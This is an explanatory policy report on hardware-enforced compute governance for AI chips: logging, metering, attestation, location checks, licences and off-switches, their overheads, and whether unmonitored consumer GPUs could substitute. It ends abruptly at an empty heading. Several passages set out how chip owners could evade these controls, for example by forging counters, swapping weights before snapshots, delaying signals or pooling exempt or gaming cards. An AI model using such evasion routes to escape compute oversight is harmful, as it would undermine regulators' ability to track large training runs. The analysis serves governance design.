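# Can AI Chips Without Built-in Controls Defeat Hardware-Enforced Compute Governance?

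## What are hardware-enforced controls, and which chips fall outside them?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems run on. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Hardware-enforced compute governance would build part of the rules into the chips themselves, which might log their work, report their location, or stop without a valid licence. Such a feature is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. A governed chip has a mechanism that is switched on and that an outside party can check. An unconstrained chip can do AI work but has no such mechanism, so a developer who dislikes the rules may use unconstrained chips instead.

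### Why chips are the target

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The work is split across thousands of chips, mostly data-centre accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which have fast memory and a fast interconnect (the links that carry data between chips). According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, and the few frontier developers were by then using clusters of more than 100,000 H100s.

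The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for focusing on compute because chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't be freely copied. It adds that frontier AI requires compute, large clusters are hard to hide, the amount of compute can be measured, and few firms are involved. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. High-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

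Existing rules take little advantage of this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP until the White House revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on the developer's own figures. Export controls have a similar weakness, because they govern the sale of a chip but give the exporting government no way to check where it goes next or how it is used there.

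Two American reports of 2024 proposed to fill the gap with hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that runs it) and, where required, a current operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, worked out one design for licences and another for limits on networking. Later that year, *Interim Report*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in which a second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, checks the chip's work against rules the parties have agreed.

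### The families of mechanism

Activity logging leaves a record that an inspector can examine later. In a design that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, firmware occasionally saves a weight snapshot, a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer must later show that the declared training run would have produced that snapshot. Logs could help enforce rules about what a developer trains and on which data, but logging alone doesn't stop a developer from breaking them.

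Compute metering measures how much computation a chip does without examining its content. A meter on the chip counts FLOP, or something easier to track such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the total. Regulators can use these totals to apply a reporting threshold, but the threshold covers a whole training run, so the totals from every chip in the run must be added together. A developer who leaves some chips out of the report can appear to fall below the threshold.

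Remote attestation lets a verifier check from a distance which firmware or software a chip is running. The chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read. It measures its own firmware, signs the measurement with that key, and sends the signed measurement to the verifier, who checks the signature with the matching public key. Attestation could enforce a rule that only approved firmware runs. Most of the other mechanisms also depend on it, because a meter reading is unreliable if the owner has rewritten the code that produced it.

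Location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to limit how far away it can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Because the signals can't travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Using several servers narrows the chip's location to a region. An owner can slow the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat the anomaly as suspicious. The natural use is export control. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible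 but not trivial, expects the checks to give investigators leads, and warns that the scheme's shortcomings have had too little attention.

Under an expiring licence, a chip keeps running at full speed only if a regulator renews the licence. The regulator signs a digital key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation on one specific chip. Each new key must have a higher serial number than the last, so old keys cannot be reused. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops. In RAND's version, it drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which unlocks chip features for customers who pay. A regulator could attach almost any condition to renewal, including the logging and metering described above.

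Off-switches build the same idea deeper into the chip. James Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls logic that the chip cannot work without, and halts that logic unless fresh authorisation arrives. Ten thousand blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari thinks this leaves little room for protection against attacks that read a chip's secrets from its power use. An off-switch could block all use of a stolen or diverted chip, so governments that import chips may object to someone else holding the key.

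Networking limits leave a chip useful alone or in a small group but are meant to make it useless in a giant cluster. RAND's "fixed set" joins chips into a pod with full-speed links inside and very slow links to the outside. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap, where each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and a regulator decides how many it may connect to. Either design could limit cluster size as long as large training runs need fast links.

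### How ready they are

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the literature up to April 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has working systems or prototypes. A "near-term" one still needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a concept without a clear route to a product. The ratings for the families above are as follows.

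| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logging | Requires R&D | Checking protocols are not yet provably secure |
| Compute metering | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |
| Remote attestation | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D for adversarial use | Owners with physical access to the chip |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance | Possible spoofing with dedicated equipment |
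| Expiring licences | Requires R&D | Security while the chip is in the owner's hands |
| Off-switches | Requires R&D | Nobody has fabricated the leading design or attacked it physically |
| Networking limits | Speculative on the chip; near-term for outside infrastructure | Nobody knows what limit would block frontier training and spare other work |

None of the seven is in the top tier. The tools Ansari rates as deployable now are outside the chip: cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls, and analysis of trade data. They don't require anything built into the chip, so in principle they can also cover unconstrained chips.

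The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies may be further along in private. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected other experts' estimates of what it would take to build mechanisms good enough for use between states, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Ansari adopts CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years of development, plus another four years before enough of the world's chips would have the feature. On that schedule, work begun in the spring of 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. The manufacturing concentration that makes a mandate possible could erode by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one, so the schedule has little slack.

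### What today's accelerators already contain

The H100 already has much of what these controls need. RAND's report, as Ansari summarises it, lists counters for FLOP, memory accesses, interconnect traffic and power, along with cryptographic keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and remote attestation. CNAS concluded on similar grounds that moderate effort could probably close the remaining gaps, though physical security would be the hard part.

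*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) gives a much less encouraging account of the same chip. It reports that the H100 has no sealed logging or hardware-level oversight, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The two accounts are compatible because Nvidia designed its security features to protect a cloud customer's data from other people, including the cloud operator. A regulator needs protection against the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and plenty of time to attack it. Nvidia treats advanced physical attacks as out of scope, and the paper cites researchers who have cheaply broken Nvidia's confidential-computing mode.

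Newer products have made the most progress on location checks. In 2025 Nvidia introduced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that runs on software the customer installs. The service was voluntary at first, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. It uses attestation to confirm that chips run approved firmware, according to Converge Digest. Blackwell chips were to get location checks first because they have more security functions than the older Ampere and Hopper generations (the H100 is a Hopper chip), according to heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the service outside the United States. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location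 checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A Blackwell chip enrolled in Fleet Intelligence is close to a governed chip, at least for location. It does not meter a training run for a regulator, and Nvidia says its GPUs contain no kill switches. Fleet Intelligence also covers a small number of chips. Nvidia puts the total at over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, roughly the size of one frontier training cluster in early 2025.

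### Four kinds of unconstrained chip

Consumer GPUs, the graphics processors in gaming and desktop computers, fall outside hardware-enforced controls by design. CNAS wanted mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, and allowed for limited ones on consumer GPUs only if export controls are later extended to them. But the two kinds of chip overlap in capability. Some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. O'Gara and colleagues suggest they may have done so to save money or to avoid export-controlled products.

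Older data-centre chips fall outside because they predate hardware-enforced controls. They belong to the installed base, meaning all the chips already sold and still usable, which grows every month that manufacturers ship accelerators without these controls. The boundary is blurry because a firmware update could add an early form of licence to some existing chips. An H100 might therefore become governed during its life, if somebody can make its owner install the update.

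Custom accelerators are chips that a company designs for its own use or for particular customers. Google's TPU is the best-known example. Such a chip may have excellent security, and CNAS notes that Google uses on-chip features to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But Google is running these checks on its own chips. Unless a regulator gets access to the checks, the chip is unconstrained, however well its designer has secured it against everyone else.

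The last kind comes from states or firms outside the regime. A mandate binds the companies that the participating governments can reach, and there are few of these for the most advanced chips. A country with its own designers and factories, most importantly China, can leave the mechanism out or put in one that its own government controls.

Using any of these chips is different from tampering with a governed chip. Tampering means defeating a control the chip has, for example by falsifying a meter or extracting a private key. It takes skill and may leave evidence, and physical tampering is hard to do at scale. Ansari expects commercial evaders to mostly target weak firmware and licence checks, and considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit thousands of chips one at a time. Better security makes tampering harder, but it doesn't stop a buyer from choosing a chip without controls.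 If it also slows the governed chip or reduces its owner's privacy, it makes the chip without controls more attractive. Smuggling is a separate problem, since a smuggled chip may or may not have controls.

### Binding a buyer, or binding everyone

How much the chips outside these controls matter depends on what the controls are for. CNAS envisioned using the controls in the near term to enforce export controls on particular chips, and later to enforce international agreements or regulations on large-scale training, whoever does it.

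Suppose an exporter sells 10,000 accelerators to a data centre in a country from which chips have been diverted to China, on condition that they stay there and respond to location checks. Even if the operator also owns a warehouse of gaming cards, the checks still show whether the accelerators have moved, and a lapsed licence still disables any that have. The controls therefore do what the exporter wanted. Chips without controls matter only if the purpose is to limit the buyer's total compute, because any substitute then adds to that total.

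A rule that applies to everyone is far more vulnerable to chips without controls. Suppose nobody may train a model above 10^25 FLOP without telling a regulator. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that rate, about 3,200 of them would reach the threshold in ninety days. If those chips had no meters, a regime with flawless meters on a million others would still miss the run, because each meter counts only its own chip's work.

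O'Gara and colleagues argue that verifying an agreement between rivals has value because it reassures each side that the other is not secretly racing ahead. A stock of chips without built-in controls that nobody can account for weakens that reassurance, even if its owner never trains anything on them.

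## What does monitoring cost the owner of a governed chip?

A company that doesn't intend to break any rules may still prefer an unconstrained chip if the governed one is slower or more trouble to own. Part of that trouble is logging overhead, which is the time, storage and computing that an owner loses to recording activity and having the records checked. If monitoring takes 10% of a chip's output, each unit of useful computing costs about 11% more, and if it takes 20%, each unit costs 25% more. An honest buyer might pay up to that much extra for the same computing on a chip without monitoring.

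A developer planning a forbidden training run would tolerate a much greater burden than monitoring imposes. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes that such a developer might pay double the cost of a run to keep it hidden. The burden therefore matters mostly for its effect on honest buyers, whose choices determine how large a legal market for unconstrained chips can survive. A larger legal market gives rule-breakers more chips to buy.

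Most of the figures are design estimates, because most of the mechanisms have not been built yet. The measured figures come from one research prototype and from confidential computing, a security mode that Nvidia already offers on its data-centre chips.

### From snapshot to inspection

A large model has too many weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards across several chips. Every training step updates the shards, so each chip's memory always holds recent weights from the run, which Shavit's logging design uses as evidence.

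The chip's firmware briefly interrupts the chip's work at random times, so that the owner can't swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The chip then sends a copy of its weights to the host computer, the server that manages the chip, which saves this weight snapshot in storage that the owner controls. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce. It either writes the hash to on-chip memory that only the firmware can change, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt, which adds a network delay to every snapshot.

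The hash commits the owner to the snapshot without revealing the weights. If an inspector later asks for the snapshot, only the original will match the hash. One shard means little on its own, so the owner must also keep a training transcript. It contains the training data in order of use, the settings (including the random-number seed), and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. At first the regulator receives only hashes of the transcript.

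Inspectors check the transcript by rerunning parts of the training. They pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one, repeat the steps in between with the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. It won't match exactly, because small hardware-level differences make even identical runs diverge. Inspectors do this on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

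This last step is unfinished. Shavit borrowed it from proof of learning, a method Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fake such proofs. The regulatory version is even harder because it has to withstand a cheater who knows the true transcript and may use more computing on the fake than on the original run.

### Pauses, storage and retraining

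The design has three sources of ongoing overhead: pauses while chips save snapshots and checkpoints, storage for the transcripts, and the computing used for partial retraining. Shavit doesn't estimate the total, but says developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than 20%. On a $500 million training run, those overheads would be $5 million and $100 million. Governments could force developers to pay, but Shavit thinks the history of arms control suggests that very strict verification can make parties less likely to comply.

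The time a run loses to snapshots depends on whether one chip's snapshot holds up all the others. Chips in the same run keep exchanging results, so if one freezes, the rest may have to wait. A rough calculation illustrates the possible loss. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and copying all of it to the host at 64 GB/s would take 1.25 seconds. Shavit's examples use a rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, so a run on 10,000 chips would produce 1,000 a day. If each one stalls the whole run, the run loses 1,250 seconds, or about 1.4% of the day. With 100,000 chips, it loses about 14%.

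On these assumptions, monitoring burdens the largest runs most, and those are the runs regulators care about most. Shavit expects the running costs to rise in proportion to a developer's total computing, but here the chip time lost to pauses rises faster, because ten times as many chips cause ten times as many pauses and each pause idles ten times as many chips.

The 14% loss is close to a worst case, though, and a sensible design could avoid most of it. The simplest change is to copy only the weights. During training, a chip's memory also holds gradients and other working data, so if the weights fill a tenth of it, the pause shrinks to an eighth of a second and the loss at 100,000 chips falls to 1.4%. But programs keep their weights in different parts of memory, and the firmware must be able to locate them. Shavit suggests that a server trusted by the regulator could check and sign the chip's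 code before it runs, but admits that this is more invasive.

A chip could also copy the weights into a spare region of its own memory. An H100's memory bandwidth is about 3 TB/s, so duplicating 8 GB would take a few milliseconds. Training could then resume while the chip sends the copy to the host. The owner would lose the use of the memory set aside for the copy.

A central server could instead trigger every chip at the same time. The whole run would then need only one 1.25-second pause every ten days, which is a negligible loss. Shavit mentions server-triggered snapshots but points out that the owner might delay the signal long enough to swap the weights.

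The regulator could instead ask for fewer snapshots, which would shift part of the burden from the owner to the inspectors. At 0.01 snapshots per chip per day, the 100,000-chip run would lose 1.4% even with full copies and full stalls. But after thirty days only about 26% of the chips would hold a snapshot, compared with 95% at the original rate, so inspectors would have to examine nearly four times as many chips.

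Storage is harder to reduce. In the same illustration, 100,000 chips produce 800 TB of snapshots a day if they copy everything, or 80 TB if they copy only the weights. The owner has to keep these until inspection, along with the transcripts, whose checkpoints may take terabytes each. Developers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes, but they can delete the old ones. The owner would also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because an inspector who finds a shard without a transcript can't tell whether it came from a small run or a large one.

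The extra computing needed for retraining depends on how much of the run the inspectors repeat. Repeating all of it would double the computing, while repeating one step in a hundred would add about 1%. Nobody knows what fraction is enough, because no known checking method reliably catches fakes. Shavit hopes for cruder tests that need less computing and would lead to retraining only when something looked wrong.

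### Controls built into the chip

Off-switches need much less record-keeping. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) estimates from the design that the ten thousand security blocks described earlier would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area, mostly for circuits that check digital signatures. The estimate leaves out the circuits that carry requests and licences around the chip. Nobody has measured the effect on speed, but the slowdown might be close to zero because Petrie would put the blocks where signals have time to spare.

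The recurring work is signing and delivering licences. Each block starts with no allowance when the chip powers on, and each licence is valid only for a random number that one block has just generated. To show that these numbers would almost never repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. At that rate, the regulator would have to sign two billion licences a day, and the owners would have to deliver them to the right chips on time.

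Metering a single chip should cost little, since the H100 already has suitable counters. Adding up the work of a whole cluster is more complicated. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how flexHEG could do it. Each chip's guarantee processor, the second processor in the sealed enclosure, keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with the highest FLOP count received for each. It attaches this list to any data it sends. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the list gives the correct total of 3,000. A single running sum would count the first chip's work twice and reach 5,000. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange.

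Data from outside the cluster causes more trouble. A developer could train a model up to the legal limit, export it, and bring it back as "data" for a supposedly new run. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would either have an auditor vouch for incoming data or hold it back for perhaps three months. Small amounts could enter freely if the system logged them. This rule would affect a developer who wants to train on last week's customer conversations far more than the 30 MB would.

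FlexHEG also has to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, or an attacker could read or alter it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power the encryption would take:

- about 3% for the fast links to neighbouring chips;
- about 11% for traffic to the chip's own high-bandwidth memory, if that needs encrypting too;
- about 0.5% for the link to the host.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and purpose-built circuits might do better. Ansari, writing a year later, notes that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

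The enclosure also adds expenses. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a chip such as Nvidia's B200, and for security reasons the owner should not open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips, which the owner would have to buy and leave idle until others fail.

They also roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is high-level buy-in. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), considers a version in which rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor and the device locks if the two disagree. Aarne and Petrie say that moving from, for example, 5% to 10% overhead would not be fatal to the proposal. The overhead they refer to is the price of duplicate parts, not a measured or predicted slowdown.

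### Measured slowdowns

Confidential computing mode is the closest thing to a governed chip that anyone has benchmarked. It encrypts data moving between the chip, the host and neighbouring chips, and it supports remote attestation, so a regulator might well require something similar. It keeps no record for a regulator, so any logging would add overhead beyond what the benchmarks measured.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with confidential mode on and off. At a fixed rate of requests, turning it on reduced the text produced per second by 15% with the smaller model and 17% with the larger one (equivalently, ordinary mode produced 17.7% and 21.1% more). They advise anyone planning a similar service to start with 15–25% extra capacity.

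Newer chips with better-tuned software do much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200s, changing only the security mode between runs. Its results and those for the H100 are below.

| Workload | Chips | Output lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
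| Running Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Running a model on untuned software | 1 B200 | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model on tuned software | 1 B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 B200s | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running the same model | 8 B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

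The spread has two separate causes. The first is that each command from the host to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. Owners can remove most of this delay themselves by using software that bundles commands instead of sending them one at a time. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, bundling cut the extra time from 141% to 4%.

The other overhead comes from encrypting traffic between chips. Better software can't remove it when the chips have to exchange a lot of data, as they do in training. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% loss to this encryption.

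The training figure is the most relevant to rules on large training runs. It means that each unit of training costs 11–15% more than on the same chip with the mode off, so switching to a substitute would save money only if the substitute raised the cost by less than that. The training figure is also three or four times the 3% that Petrie and Aarne estimated for encrypting the same kind of link. Their 3% is a share of an H100's computing power, while the training figure is time lost on real jobs, but the gap is still a reason to be wary of low overhead estimates for designs that nobody has built. The overhead for a frontier run could be higher again, because Asad and Grunseid measured a single server and say that traffic between servers is harder to handle in this mode.

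Confidential mode would also lengthen the pauses for weight snapshots. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted link to the host carries only about 10 GB/s, because a single processor core does the encryption for each chip. Copying 80 GB would take 8 seconds instead of 1.25, and the 10,000-chip run in the earlier example would lose about 9% of the day to these pauses instead of 1.4%.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way of monitoring chips that needs no trusted hardware. A remote checker sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, and a chip that is busy with something else answers late. The researchers ran several kinds of puzzle continuously for ten minutes while language models ran on the same chips. The puzzles competed with the models for circuits and memory. Output fell noticeably and power use rose.

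Their other test checks the chip's memory. The checker fills a large part of it with random data and requests calculations that depend on that data at unpredictable moments. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. The test had a negligible effect on speed and power, but the random data took up 60 GB on an H100. That might be acceptable if the owner has promised not to run large models, but for a chip that is legitimately training one, losing three-quarters of the memory would be worse than almost any slowdown in the table.

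### Secrets, liability and shutdown

For a frontier developer, losing a few per cent of speed may matter less than the risk of a leak. A training transcript contains much of what a rival would want to know: the data, the settings and the model at every stage. Shavit would protect these secrets with the hashes and the trusted cluster, but keeping such a cluster compatible with each developer's equipment could be difficult. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners could keep the logs, like an aircraft's black box, and disclose them only after an incident, or that regulators could receive them after a delay, once the secrets in them were out of date. Either option would make monitoring easier to accept, but regulators might discover a violation only when the model was already in use.

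Confidential mode also disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools, because their output could reveal protected data. Engineers use these tools to find out why a run is slow, so losing them may leave some runs slower than they could be. Benchmarks would not show that the mode was the cause.

Records also create legal exposure. Shavit compares the system to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. A company that lost a transcript through carelessness could look much like one that was hiding a violation. Petrie and Aarne propose rechecking old logs whenever detection software improves. This would deter cheats, who could never be sure they had escaped detection, but honest companies could also face questions about work they finished years ago. Automated checks will sometimes flag innocent work, and the developer may then have to choose between revealing it and remaining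 under suspicion.

Licences and off-switches also give owners reason to fear that someone else could stop their chips. Petrie considers how this could happen by accident or attack. If the regulator's signing keys were destroyed, the chips would be permanently useless, and if the connection to the regulator failed, they would stop when their licences ran out. The proposed remedies are backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or hand-carried storage devices. Requiring several parties to sign together would guard against a thief with a single key.

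These precautions protect against accidents better than they ease distrust. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the guarantee processors for another, it could use deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism to restrict the other's chips. Ansari considers importing governments' objection to remote disablement political rather than technical. Even a small risk of losing the chips can outweigh the slowdowns. An owner who sees a 2% chance each year of losing them altogether faces an expected loss of 2% of their value a year, about as much as well-tuned inference loses in confidential mode. A defence ministry would probably put the risk higher, and might refuse a governed chip however large the discount.

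### Exemptions for small users

Small users have few secrets that a foreign government would want, but they also have few staff to maintain transcripts and answer inspectors. Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research, where compliance would be too burdensome. Other chips do scientific work such as climate modelling, which firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish from training. Until someone finds a way, Shavit accepts that a fraction of chips must run without the logging firmware. The system could then verify the use of only those chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring.

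Every exempt chip is an unconstrained chip that the rules allow. If a regime covered a million H100s and exempted 1% of them, 10,000 chips would be exempt, about three times as many as the earlier example needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. Somebody would still have to gather them in one place. Shavit suggests restricting the links between exempt chips so that they can't work together on a large run, though inspectors would need a way to confirm afterwards how the owner had connected them.

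Aarne and Petrie think a regime could probably exempt consumer GPUs, which would spare gamers the burdens of monitoring. The exemption is based on the judgement that nobody will be able to train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers, but a buyer could put the same cards in a data centre.

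## Are consumer graphics cards a cheaper and obtainable substitute?

Filling a data centre with gaming cards makes sense if they do the same work more cheaply than governed chips, or if they do work that the controls on governed chips would block. A gaming card costs far less than a data-centre accelerator, but replacing one accelerator takes several cards, plus extra servers, cabling and electricity, so the sticker price alone doesn't show which is cheaper.

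### The overhead at which a buyer would switch

A fair comparison uses the cost per useful FLOP, which is what the owner spends on a chip over its life divided by the FLOP it contributes to the job. That spending covers the chip itself, its share of a server and network, its electricity, and the engineers who keep it running. A chip always contributes fewer FLOP than its rated maximum, because it is idle part of the time while it waits for data.

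Let G be the cost per useful FLOP of a governed chip before any monitoring, and U the same cost for an unconstrained chip. If monitoring takes a share h of the governed chip's output, its cost per useful FLOP rises to G ÷ (1 − h). An owner can include storage and staff costs in h by converting them into an equivalent loss of output. The unconstrained chip has no logging overhead, but its owner may face an expected penalty, P, equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss, divided by the total FLOP the chip delivers.

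A buyer who cares only about cost will switch when

G ÷ (1 − h) > U + P

so the overhead at which the two options cost the same is

h* = 1 − G ÷ (U + P)

If the two chips cost the same and there is no penalty, h* is zero, so any overhead would lead the buyer to choose the unconstrained chip. If the unconstrained chip is cheaper, h* is negative, and the buyer would choose it even if monitoring added no overhead.

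A penalty raises the switching point. Suppose the two chips cost the same, a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the unconstrained cluster during its life, and the owner would then lose twice the cluster's lifetime cost in confiscated equipment and fines. P is then 20% of U, and h* is about 17%. But P is close to zero for a buyer who can legally use gaming cards.

The formula applies to work that either chip could do. If a governed chip's controls block a forbidden training run, the chip does none of that work, which is like an overhead of 100%. The developer must then decide whether the run is worth U + P. Scarcer cards or heavier penalties affect that decision, but lower logging overhead does not.

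### The IAPS study

The main study of gaming cards as a substitute is Erich Grunewald's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (IAPS, 2024). It is about export controls, not controls built into chips, and examines how far Chinese companies could get by collecting high-end American gaming cards. Those companies could not legally buy the most advanced American accelerators, so they had a stronger reason to accept an inferior chip than a buyer who dislikes logging.

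The study simulates a "stockpiler" acquiring as many cards as its circumstances allow. To estimate how well the cards would work in large AI jobs, Grunewald reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing. The simulations cover three scenarios up to 2035:

- In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking the United States into stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip making largely succeeded and policy on gaming cards didn't change much.
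- In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, since imports on that scale would probably trigger countermeasures, and used it as an upper bound.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler has less access to the legal market and must get some of its cards through illicit trade.

A well-funded effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer graphics cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly a factor of three. At the time, developers typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs.

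High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and gave about three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that, in practice, a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. Gaming cards have less computing power and lower memory bandwidth, and data-centre chips are improving faster. Gaming cards also have awkward driver software, do not fit many servers, and get limited support from the manufacturer. IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome these problems.

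The stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with the compute that IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but it could not keep up with the frontier. It would probably provide a fifth or less of the compute that IAPS forecast from AI chips made in China, so the incentive to collect gaming cards depends largely on how successful those chips are.

The stockpile looks much bigger when measured against a fixed training threshold. In the earlier example, 3,200 H100s reached 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. At three cards per H100, 9,600 cards, or about 1% of a million-card stockpile, could match that if they trained one model together efficiently over slow links.

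### The study's ratios in the cost model

On chip prices alone, gaming cards are much cheaper by the study's ratios. If three cards can replace one accelerator and each costs a tenth as much, the replacement costs 30% of the accelerator's price. If it took five cards, they would cost half as much as the accelerator. The switching overhead is negative in both cases, so buyers should prefer gaming cards even to accelerators without monitoring.

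Costs beyond the chips themselves narrow the price gap between consumer cards and data-center chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses $26,000 as the price of an H100 in 2025. *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a price guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs that was updated in October 2026, lists an H200, the H100's successor with more memory, at about $31,000. It lists a server containing eight H200s at $315,000, which leaves about $8,000 per chip for the rest of the server.

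The table below includes an assumed $4,000 per accelerator for networking, and $4,000 per gaming card for the server and network together. It also includes four years of electricity at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 40% for cooling and the rest of the server. Each gaming card is assumed to draw 450 watts, like Nvidia's RTX 4090.

| Lifetime cost | One H100 | Three gaming cards | Five gaming cards |
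|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $26,000 | $7,800 | $13,000 |
| Server and network | $12,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Electricity | $3,400 | $6,600 | $11,000 |
| Total before engineering | $41,400 | $26,400 | $44,000 |

If three consumer cards can replace an H100, the buyer saves 36%, or $15,000, over four years. That saving has to cover any extra engineering. Replacing ten H100s would save $150,000, which might not pay one specialist for a year, but replacing a thousand would save $15 million, enough to hire a team. This favours large buyers, but their biggest training jobs are also the hardest to run over slow links.

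If replacing one H100 takes five consumer cards, the cards cost about 6% more than the H100, and a buyer would switch to them once the overhead from controls exceeded about 6%. On these assumptions, the answer depends on which card count in the study's range is right. At three cards per accelerator, the buyer should already have switched. At five, the buyer would accept light monitoring but not the 10–13% loss that confidential computing mode causes when training on Nvidia's B200.

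One test of running models had a similar result to the three-card case. Peck reports in *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* that the company io.net found that clusters of RTX 4090s delivered 62–78% of the output of H100 hardware at roughly half the cost. That works out at 19–36% less per unit of output. io.net has an interest in the result because it develops a cloud service that uses such clusters.

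### Prices in late 2026

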